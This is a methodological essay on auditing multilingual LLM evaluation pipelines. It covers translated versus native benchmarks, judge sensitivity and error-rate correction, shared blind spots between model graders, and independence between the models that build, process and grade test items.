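According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, researchers at Alibaba and partner institutions analysed 2,024 benchmarks published between 2021 and 2024. Human evaluations correlated more strongly with results on tests originally written in a language than with results on translated tests. Human translations also did better than machine translations.

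The size of the gap seems to depend on what a test covers. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on seven native test sets in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and on DeepL's translations of MMLU into the same languages. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau was as high as 0.89 where the native test covered school and university subjects that MMLU also covers. Ignoring ties, this means the two tests ordered roughly 95% of pairs of models the same way. For a test about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, which corresponds to roughly 75% of pairs.

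Strong models do well on most tests, so translated and native scores would agree somewhat anyway. The researchers therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. For questions from Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For the questions about Sweden, it added nothing statistically significant, possibly partly because that test was the only one with free-text answers. None of the tests covered polite refusals, but understanding one probably depends more on local knowledge than answering a physics question does.

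Careful human translation can also produce sound items. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three linguists from their own team check samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks. The linguists found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated HellaSwag, although they often disagreed about whether an item was flawed or severely flawed. They found no severely flawed items among 109 from a version of Winogrande that people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

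*MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, compared human and machine translations of the same questions. Every model scored lower on average with the machine translations, but the models' rankings hardly changed (correlation 0.97). Like other results about rankings, this is little help in an audit of a single pipeline.

### People who edit a model's draft

Many teams save time by giving native speakers a model's draft to correct. For most of its tests in 16 languages besides English, *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had three native speakers each edit the same draft, written by Google Translate or GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B then scored the edits and explained the errors it found, and low-scoring edits went back for revision. The researchers had planned for a fourth person to choose the best version, but that person tended to pick whichever came first,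 so they had GPT-4o-mini choose instead.

The three speakers are less independent than they seem, because they all started from the same draft. Models also scored the speakers' work after they had finished. If a speaker used an idiom that Qwen misread, a low score could push the speaker towards a more literal wording. *BenchMAX* also tests both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini.

Editing the translations changed the results. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 39.4% with the edited translations, 37.8% with GPT-4o-mini's unedited ones and 36.9% with Google Translate's. Huang and colleagues conclude that scores from unedited translations understate the models' ability. That is plausible, but higher scores alone do not prove it, especially when the tested model helped approve the wording.

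An editor mostly changes what looks wrong. One *BenchMAX* item asks for an advertisement based on the line "Get 40 miles per gallon on the highway". The Chinese editor reworded the instructions but kept the miles and gallons, although drivers in China measure fuel use in litres per 100 kilometres. This was reasonable because the task was to translate the English faithfully. But an editor with the same approach would leave most model-written refusals in the housing survey unchanged. The Japanese for "No, I do not want an AI to decide" is correct, so the editor would have no reason to replace it with *kekkō desu*.

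Editing is still much better than no human check. In the Icelandic study, people had verified and corrected one set of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia articles. The linguists rated this set well above a similar, unchecked set written by Gemini, in which fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. Editors can remove faulty items, but they have to write new ones to fill gaps in the test.

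### Labels for what people actually said

A speaker produces reference labels by reading each original reply and recording its meaning before seeing the pipeline's label or the grader's verdict. The sample has to include outputs that the grader approved. In the 1,000-item audit with ρ = 0.5, a speaker who checked only the flagged labels would find none of the 80 missed errors. A random sample of 100 approved labels would contain about eight errors. Finding eight would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% for the error rate among approved labels, which is imprecise but enough to show that the reported 2% is wrong.

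In early 2025, government AI safety institutes and partner bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere carried out a large check of this kind, described by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 answered prompts about crime, privacy and similar subjects in ten languages. A third model, deliberately chosen from a different family, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People then reviewed the answers and disagreed with the judge in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

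For one set of prompts, the Japanese team published the full counts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals the judge recognised | 67 | 150 |

The judge missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers and almost two-thirds of the other's, although it came from neither model's family. Every answer it rejected was unacceptable, so a team that reviewed only the rejections would have found no errors.

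The missed refusals resemble the problem with *kekkō desu*. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only when they came at the start of an answer, but the models often gave an explanation first. In Swahili, it classified an answer that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. These refusals came from chatbots rather than survey respondents, and newer judges may do better.

The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have led them to agree with it too often, so the judge could be less reliable than the table suggests. In a later exercise, the institutes hid the verdicts from reviewers and tested models in nine languages as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that people disagreed with one judge on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with another on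 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the averages at about 23% and 28% and notes that the judges were more lenient than people in most languages. Because the tasks and models also changed, nobody can tell how much of the increase in disagreement came from hiding the verdicts.

### Planted errors

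Real errors can be slow to collect. If a pipeline gets 2% of its outputs wrong, a speaker has to read about 2,500 outputs to find 50 errors. It is quicker for the speaker to plant 50 errors in correct outputs, for example by changing "refuses" to "accepts" or deleting a condition from a summary. The team then mixes the altered outputs with ordinary ones before grading. The grader's sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs it approves.

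Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. Labelling "No, I do not want an AI to decide" as "accepts" tests only whether the grader recognises a plain refusal, which almost any grader can. It doesn't test whether the grader can interpret an ambiguous reply such as *kekkō desu*. A model is a poor choice for planting errors because it is likely to plant only mistakes it can recognise. Speakers of the language can plant them in the kinds of reply that real respondents give, including indirect and dialect ones.

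### Correcting the reported error rate

If a team knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate how many errors the pipeline really made. The grader's flags consist of real errors that it caught and correct outputs that it wrongly rejected:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests:

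true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the formula for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use it to estimate the share of correct answers rather than errors, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.

Suppose an audit reports an error rate of 2%, and the grader catches 20% of real errors and never rejects a correct output. The true rate is then 0.02 / 0.2, or 10%. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, specificity is 0.99 and the estimate falls to 0.01 / 0.19, or about 5.3%. If it wrongly rejects 2%, false alarms account for all the reported errors and the estimate is zero.

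Such small differences in specificity are hard to measure. A grader that approves every output in a sample of 100 correct ones could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct outputs with no false alarms.

Sensitivity is uncertain too. If the grader found 10 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.11 to 0.33. The same reported rate of 2% then gives very different estimates:

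| Sensitivity | True rate if specificity is 1 | True rate if specificity is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 18% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.33 | 6% | 3% |

If the grader found 100 of 500 planted errors, the interval for its sensitivity would narrow to about 0.17 to 0.24. The true rate would then be between about 8% and 12% if specificity were 1.

All these figures assume that the grader catches real errors as often as planted ones. If it caught 80% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, the team would divide the observed 2% by 0.8 and report 2.5% when the true rate was 10%.

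*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, and their confidence intervals allowed for the small size of the calibration set. They acknowledge that the method assumes the model is equally accurate throughout the larger set.

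### Why each language needs its own labels

That assumption is especially doubtful in a multilingual audit. Suppose a grader never raises a false alarm but catches 80% of errors in Spanish and 20% in Yorùbá. A team that plants the same number of errors in both languages and pools the results would use a sensitivity of 50% for both.

| | Spanish | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error rate | 4% | 3% |
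| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity | 8% | 6% |
| Corrected with the language's own sensitivity | 5% | 15% |

The pooled correction makes the pipeline look better in Yorùbá than in Spanish, when its error rate there is three times as high.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal when comparing models. It measured judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3. A newer Gemma model, judging the same two sets of answers, scored 0.53 and 0.18. In one comparison, using a single estimate of the judge's accuracy for both models made the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The study did not compare languages, but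 a judge whose accuracy varies this much between two models' answers to the same questions could easily vary between Spanish and Yorùbá.

The problem is milder in the Japanese counts. The judge caught 51% of Model 1's unacceptable answers. If the team had used that figure to correct Model 2's reported rate of 2.75%, it would have estimated 5.4%, while people found 7.5%. The difference between the judge's catch rates for the two models could be due to chance, which is another reason to collect more labels.

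No correction can restore items missing from the test, because the formula estimates the error rate only for the graded items. In the earlier example with 60 missing items, even a perfect correction would give an error rate of 4.3% instead of 10%.

### Whether a model's score predicts human judgement

Because hiring speakers is expensive, a team might let several strong models produce the reference labels. A grader could then look accurate only because it agrees with other models. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested for this in translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon.

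DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok models translated 15,493 passages into English. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled 3,000 of the translations as valid, a minor error or a major error, with a published human translation for reference. Separately, the same three models scored the quality of each translation without seeing the human version. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations, also with the published version for reference.

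The table shows how well the scores identified major errors. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen translation with a major error received a worse score than a randomly chosen translation without one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Who scored the translations | Tested on the models' labels | Tested on Metzger's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The three models that also produced the labels | 0.970 | 0.924 |
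| Models similar to the translators | 0.885 | 0.789 |

A score of 0.924 against a human's labels is good evidence that the strong models detected real errors and did not merely agree with one another. Metzger chose many of the 500 translations because they were difficult or because the two groups of scorers disagreed about them, so harder items could explain much of the fall from 0.970. They could also explain much of the other group's drop in accuracy, which was even larger although that group had no part in the labelling. Some of the strong models' drop might still reflect circularity, since they produced both the scores and the labels behind the 0.970.

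One of the study's comparisons makes the scores look worse than they are. Reviewing the 10% of translations with the worst scores caught 81.6% of major errors according to the models' labels but 47.3% according to Metzger's. Metzger's set contained 91 major errors, and 10% of the set was 50 translations, so even a perfect ranking could have caught only 55%.

The panel of models missed five of the 190 errors that Metzger identified, which is evidence against the worry that strong models all overlook the same mistakes. But the set of 500 translations contained an unusually large share that the panel had already marked as wrong. The panel had approved 213 of the 500, and the five missed errors were among these. At the same rate, it would have missed about 58 errors among the 2,456 translations it approved in the larger set. The panel also had a published human translation to consult, which would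 not exist for a new survey reply.

### Errors that two reviewers both miss

If two speakers check the same outputs separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. If one reviewer finds n₁ errors, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

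The second reviewer found m of the n₁ errors the first reviewer found. If the reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the second reviewer should have found about the same share of all errors.

Suppose there are 100 real errors and each of two reviewers finds 50. If their lists share 25 errors, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 25 = 100, which is correct. Together they have found 75, so the team can estimate that about 25 remain.

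But the more blind spots two reviewers share, the more complete their work appears. If both notice blunt mistakes and overlook the same regional idioms, their lists might share 40 errors. The estimated total is then 62.5. The reviewers have found 60 different errors, so the team would conclude that only two or three remain, when 40 actually remain.

Metzger's figures show how large this effect can be when both reviewers are models. In one comparison, the strong models' scores caught 169 major errors and the other models' scores caught 127, including 122 that both caught. From these counts, the formula estimates about 176 errors in total. The two sets of scores had caught 174 between them, so a team would expect to have missed only two. The labels listed 207 errors, so the scores had missed 33.

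A second comparison used two automatic checks, one based on back-translation and the other on how unusual a passage was and how much its translations differed. They caught 139 and 147 errors, with 128 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 160 errors, but the panel of models put the total at 207. Because the panel's total also came from models, it may be too low as well.

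Two people can also share blind spots, for example if they grew up in the same city. The estimate is more useful if the reviewers differ in region, age or background, but it is safest to treat it as a minimum. It can also be too high if each reviewer tends to catch errors that the other misses.

### Limits of human evidence

Native speakers disagree more in some languages than in others. In *Gold vs. Translation*, three professionals per language decided whether each of 100 questions required knowledge of the local culture. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. When asked what kind of knowledge a question required, all three chose different answers for 23 of the 500 questions, 13 of them in Lithuanian.

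The correction formula treats human labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. In the 1,000-item audit, a speaker who wrongly marked 2% of the 900 correct labels as errors would add 18 false errors to the 100 real ones. Some replies also have no single correct label, so a speaker who reads *kekkō desu* without the preceding conversation should be able to answer "could be either". The institutes added a "not applicable" option for difficult cases, but in the later exercise some annotators used such a label readily while others forced themselves to choose between pass and fail.

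One speaker cannot represent every variety of a language. The Canadian team that reviewed Farsi translated the prompts into formal Farsi, although people may write to chatbots quite differently, and a single person made the observations. The team recommends including speakers of Dari and Tajik, which are closely related to Farsi. The reviewer's location also matters. For Cantonese, the team wrote the prompts in the Hong Kong variety but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping would not have infringed it there.

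Qualified speakers may also use models themselves. The Belebele paper states that experts translated its reading tests entirely without machine translation. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt this for the Icelandic version. In one question, all the possible answers are countries or other political territories, and the correct one is Turkey. The Icelandic text has *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. A fluent speaker is unlikely to make that mistake, but a machine translating the word without context could. A better translation system would have written *Tyrkland*, leaving no such clue that a machine had done the work.

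## What independence between the three stages requires

If a machine translated part of the Icelandic Belebele, then hiring experts did not keep a model out of the builder's role. Independence in an audit has four parts that matter here: separate origin, separate information, low shared error and separate control. A team can secure one without the others. No study has tested all four together, so the tests, the crossed design and the ten-language plan below are inferences from research on single roles.

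### Four requirements and a test for each

Two models have separate origins if they share no base model and neither was trained on the other's outputs. Shared training data also weakens the separation, but most large models were probably trained on much of the same web text, so a team can reduce this overlap but not remove it. A team can start by asking both developers which base model they started from and whether they used another model's outputs in training.

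A provenance test can partly check whether the models used at two stages are independent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that needs only the models' outputs. The tester sends both models many random prompts, counts how often their outputs match, and compares this rate with the rate for unrelated control models. An unusually high rate suggests that one model derives from the other.

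Passing a test of independence between models may not be enough. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared models' weights and found strong evidence of a link for all 69 related pairs among 21 models. But it defines two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one was distilled from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) works without weights but needs a record of the order in which a model was trained on its data, which developers may not want to disclose. The tests are also costly to run.

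Separate information means the grader has evidence about the speaker's meaning that the pipeline did not produce. The grader should at least read the original reply and the conversation before it. A team can test this by pairing the same pipeline English, "He accepts", with two Japanese replies, one a plain acceptance and the other a plain refusal. A grader that gives the same verdict both times is either ignoring the Japanese or unable to read it.

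Graders can look reliable without meeting this requirement. In *M-GATE*, the average score from three model judges correlated with the average from three people at 0.78 in low-resource languages and 0.80 in high-resource ones. But the judges compared an English text with its English back-translation, so they did not have to read the low-resource language.

A team can measure shared error only with human labels, which it needs in every language. Speakers of each language label a random sample of replies, and the team counts how many of the pipeline's errors the grader approved. Suppose speakers find 15 errors in 150 replies and the grader approved 12 of those errors. The grader missed 80% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%.

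A judge's general agreement with people is a poor substitute for this count. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each judge also rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that were simply correct. An audit of indirect replies depends on such unexpected but valid readings.

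Measured errors are also a better basis than reputation for choosing a panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes. Replacing some of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th to 32nd improved both the panel's accuracy and its effective size, because the strongest models largely duplicated each other.

Separate control applies to people rather than models. The team that built the pipeline should not be able, on its own, to remove test items, change the pass mark or stop publication. An outsider can check this by asking who could do each of these things and by comparing the final audit with a dated copy of the test items and pass mark from before the first run.

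### Meeting one requirement without the others

Each of these audits of the housing survey meets one requirement and can still pass a pipeline that misreads *kekkō desu*:

| Requirement met | The audit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate origin | A GPT model grades a Claude pipeline but sees only its English translation | The refusal has already become "That's fine" |
| Separate information | A Claude model grades the same pipeline from the original Japanese | It misreads the phrase as the pipeline did |
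| Low shared error | Speakers confirm that the grader catches 80 of 100 errors | The pipeline's developers delete 60 of the flagged items as "ambiguous" |
| Separate control | A university chooses the items and publishes what it likes | It uses the pipeline's own model as the grader |

In the third audit, 20 flags remain among 940 items, so the reported error rate falls from 8% to 2.1% even though the grader worked correctly.

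The university is the easiest case to overlook because readers tend to trust an outside auditor. It might choose the pipeline's model for a good reason, such as that the model handles Japanese better than any other available. But if the model misreads the same replies in the pipeline and in the audit, the university will, in good faith, report an error rate that is too low.

Research teams have built audits with similar gaps. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test. This keeps a judge from favouring its own family, but judges from other companies may still share the tested model's mistakes. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey of multilingual judges, Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) graded answers in Yorùbá with judges from three families (GPT, Gemini and Claude), but no person checked the verdicts.

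### Crossing builders, processors and graders

A team that wants to know which overlap is affecting its results can vary which model family fills each of the three roles. With three families, each one builds a set of items, processes all three sets, and grades every output, giving 27 combinations of builder, processor and grader. If each family writes 200 items in a language, the design produces 600 items, 1,800 outputs and 5,400 verdicts without human labour.

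A simple model of the share of outputs marked correct is

score = μ + Bᵢ + Pⱼ + Gₖ + α·[i = j] + β·[j = k] + γ·[i = k]

Here i is the builder's family, j the processor's and k the grader's. μ is the overall level, and B, P and G are the main effects of the three roles. Each square bracket equals 1 if the two families inside it are the same and 0 if they differ.

The three pair terms are easy to estimate by hand. In each row of this invented example, every family appears equally often in every role, so differences in difficulty, ability and strictness cancel out:

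| Families in the three roles | Combinations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All different | 6 | 80% |
| Only builder and processor the same | 6 | 84% |
| Only processor and grader the same | 6 | 87% |
| Only builder and grader the same | 6 | 79% |
| All the same | 3 | 93% |

Subtracting the first row gives α = 4 points, β = 7 and γ = −1. Together they predict 90% when one family is used in every role. The observed 93% would mean that full overlap adds three points beyond the pairwise effects, and the team could add a fourth term for it.

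B measures how easy each builder's items are, and the differences between builders can be large. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer of flawed answers to 200 questions. The average accuracy of seven judges fell by 17.8 points, even though GPT-4o had rated both sets as equally subtle. The judges' ranking mostly stayed the same. A pass rate of 90% therefore means little unless the reader knows which model wrote the test.

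P is the quality of each pipeline as the graders score it, and G is each grader's leniency. *GIM* (2026) estimates leniency for five judges so that a team can use any one of them and put the result on a common scale. This corrects for a judge that is strict about everything, but not for one that misreads particular phrases.

A positive α means that pipelines do better on items from their own family than the main effects predict. B already accounts for difficulty, so a family that writes hard items does not distort α. Hard items could explain why Claude and Qwen3 models did worse on their own families' questions in one part of *BenchBench* (2026).

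A positive β means that graders give their own family's pipeline extra credit. This could come from family preference or from shared errors, and β does not distinguish between them. The team has to check human labels for the outputs that gained the credit. If speakers consider most of those outputs wrong, the overlap in model family between pipeline and grader is hiding errors.

γ measures whether graders score answers to their own family's items higher or lower than expected, whichever pipeline produced them. A negative value could arise if a grader shares a mistake in the builder's answer key and marks down pipelines that read the reply correctly.

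Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges' overall preference for their own output was indistinguishable from zero, partly because some judges favoured their own output and others marked it down. Estimating each pair term separately for each family avoids this cancellation. It raises the number of pair terms from three to nine, which 27 averages are still enough to estimate.

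With only three families, some of these terms will differ from zero by chance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by running its estimates on artificial data that contained no effect. An audit team could do the same and ignore any term no larger than those the artificial data produced.

*AgentJudgeBench* shows that crossed designs are practical at scale. It combined five tool-using models, six judges and three levels of difficulty, for 90 combinations and more than 320,000 judgements. But it did not vary who wrote the tasks, so it could not estimate the builder's effect.

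### What the 27 combinations cannot reveal

If all three families misread *kekkō desu* as consent, every combination scores the reply as correct. μ rises slightly, the pair terms stay the same, and the team sees only a good result. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. On 29 of those, they all gave the same wrong label, so comparing their labels would not have revealed the error.

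Even a pattern that people notice can be hard to explain. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest their judges may all read too literally, share training habits, avoid the top grades or lack conventions that the human raters knew. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations.

The design also cannot measure the effect of anything the team holds constant. If every grader uses the same rubric, the rubric's effect becomes part of μ, and the same is true of a single prompt or dialect.

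A human arm deals with the errors common to every model. Speakers write a fourth set of items, and speakers also judge a sample of the outputs. In this invented example, each figure is an average over the three pipelines:

| | Graded by models | Graded by speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Items built by models | 92% | 88% |
| Items built by speakers | 87% | 71% |

The models and the speakers differ by four points on the model-built items, but by 16 on the items that speakers wrote. A team that asked speakers to check only the model-built items would have concluded that its graders were nearly right. Speakers may have chosen unusually difficult expressions, so the 71% is not an estimate of accuracy on real replies.

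The human arm can be small. If the outputs are categories, a speaker only has to label 40 replies from each of the two sources. All three pipelines process the same 80 replies, so a line of code can check all 240 outputs against those labels. Summaries take longer because someone has to read each one.

Human labels can also test a pair term. When Awuni and colleagues added the consensus of two human raters to their regression, the same-family coefficient changed only from 0.370 to 0.382. The quality differences that those raters could see therefore did not explain the judges' preference for models from their own family.

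### A plan for ten languages

Suppose the housing survey covers English, Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil, Swahili, Yorùbá and Aymara. One model family runs the pipeline and wrote the first audit set. The team can pay qualified speakers for 150 hours of work but has found nobody to review Aymara. The hours and thresholds here are illustrative.

The first money should go to labels for real replies, chosen at random and read without any model output. Real replies contain expressions that no builder thought of, so these labels test the pipeline and reduce the dependence on the model-written items at the same time. If the survey has not started, the team can collect replies in a pilot. Ten hours in each of the nine other languages might look like this:

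| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| One speaker labels 150 real replies | 5 |
| A second speaker labels 30 of the same replies | 1 |
| Speakers write 40 items with indirect, regional or very polite wording | 2 |
| Speakers plant 40 errors in correct summaries | 2 |

The builder is therefore the first role to separate. Better grading cannot recover items that are missing from the test, and once speakers have supplied both the replies and the labels, the team needs a model to grade only the summaries, not the categories. It can try a grader from another family straight away, since this takes few resources, and keep it if it catches at least as many of the planted errors as the old one without raising more false alarms.

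The first round uses 90 hours. The remaining 60 are enough for another 350 labels in each of five languages, at 30 labels an hour. These extra labels should go to languages where the first result was unclear and where someone will act on the figures. If the pipeline has plainly failed in a language, it should be repaired before more labels are collected there.

The team should set its threshold before it sees any results. If it will accept an error rate of up to 5%, it can pass a language when the whole 95% interval is below 5%, fail it when the whole interval is above, and withhold a verdict otherwise. For 150 labels, this means:

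| Errors found in 150 replies | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Pass |
| 3 to 12 | Withhold |
| 13 or more | Fail |

The middle range is wide because 150 labels is a small sample. A pipeline with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about 42% of the time with 150 labels, but about 95% of the time with 500, which is why there is a second round.

Even a 5% threshold may be too lenient. If 5% of all replies were refusals that the pipeline recorded as acceptances, a reported acceptance rate of 71% should have been 66%. A team that wants to compare countries whose rates differ by a few points would need a stricter threshold, and it should report the direction of the errors as well as their number.

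Auditors also have reason to withhold a verdict if the two speakers disagree on more replies than the pipeline got wrong, or if the sample contains almost no indirect refusals. For summaries, the same applies if the grader caught so few planted errors that no correction could give a useful estimate.

For Aymara, the team should report the number of replies and state that their accuracy is unknown. It should leave Aymara out of any overall accuracy figure, publish the survey's totals with and without it, and keep the original replies so that an Aymara speaker can check them later. The team can still treat disagreement between models as a warning, but it should not become more confident in a result because the models agree. If the Aymara result would affect who receives a service, the team should withhold it.

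NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent checks of software on major space projects. A project that qualifies for a check but does not receive funding for it must either pay for the check itself or obtain a formal waiver. An audit team that publishes results for an unreviewed language could likewise record who made that decision and why.

### What existing guidance covers

Existing guidance covers parts of this. The checklist in *Déjà Vu*, by researchers at Cohere and Google, covers whether people wrote or edited the prompts, whether the team measured translation quality, and whether its metrics suit every language. It also lists significance tests, results by language, and the release of prompts and outputs. It has no question about overlap between the prompt writer, the tested model and the judge.

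An experiment in the same paper suggests that such a question would be useful. GPT-4o compared the answers of Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B to prompts in five languages. Aya led by an average of 18 percentage points on the original prompts, 20 after Google Translate had translated them into another language and back, and 32 after a larger Aya model had done so. The researchers suggest that Aya copes better with translated text because of its training. The experiment included only one related pair of models, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the family link.

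The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* is stronger on grading. It recommends validating the judge in each language, reporting uncertainty for each language, using more than one judge, and documenting annotators' language skills and conflicts of interest. The survey's findings support these recommendations, since eight of its 33 papers had no check against human or other trusted labels, and three of those eight graded low-resource languages. Another paper built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

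The survey's main text warns that, in languages few models cover, the writer and the judge may come from the same small set of models. The checklist has no question about this overlap, so a team could answer yes to every question while using several judges related to the models in its pipeline.

Software engineers have a much older definition of independence. The engineering body IEEE (2005) distinguished three kinds in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012, which covers checking that software meets its requirements and its users' needs. Technical independence means that the people checking the software did not develop it and that they form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the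 budget. IEEE (2025) published the current edition of the standard, and NASA still requires all three kinds.

The 2004 edition also requires checkers who use the same tool as the developers to test it for errors that could hide errors in the software. This is similar to measuring shared error in a model grader. But the edition exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use. A language model's popularity is no evidence that it can interpret a Yorùbá proverb that the pipeline misread, though a team might think it qualifies the model for this exemption.

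The standard is weakest on mistakes that separate teams share. One of its suggested methods is to compare software with a separately built prototype. The standard describes similar errors from two independent sources as unlikely, although Knight and Leveson had found otherwise in 1986.

| Requirement | *Déjà Vu* | 2026 survey | IEEE 1012, 2004 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate origin | No question | Several judges, which may be related | Separate tools, or tests of shared ones |
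| Separate information | No question | No question | Checkers form their own view of the problem |
| Low shared error | Suitable metrics in each language | Judge validated in each language | Tests of some shared tools |
| Separate control | Release of prompts and outputs | Annotators' conflicts of interest | Separate management and budget |

### When partial overlap is acceptable

Full separation is expensive, and some audits can do without it. Early in development, a grader from the pipeline's own family can find faults quickly. If it flags 20 errors and a speaker of the language confirms them, the team can fix them even if the grader missed others. A perfect score from the same grader after those fixes is weak evidence that no errors remain, so the team can use its scores to reject a version but not to approve one.

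Overlap also matters less when the grader has a clear answer to compare with. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had two Claude models and a GPT model grade solutions to puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude models a bonus of 1.4 points when the reference answers were fragmentary, but the researchers found no family preference once the answers were clean. The reference answers should still come from outside the pipeline's model family, or the grader will apply that family's mistakes.

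A much stronger grader from the same family may catch more errors than an unrelated one of ordinary ability, but using a separate family can sometimes reduce the overlap in errors considerably. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online products, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The team can choose between the two graders by testing both on the same labels from speakers of the language being audited, because the better grader in English may not be the better one in Yorùbá.

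The stronger grader's advantage can also disappear. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because the judges marked correct answers wrong on questions they could not answer correctly. If a team upgrades its pipeline but keeps the old grader, some of the improvements will therefore appear in the audit as new errors. The team should repeat the comparison with human labels whenever it changes either model.
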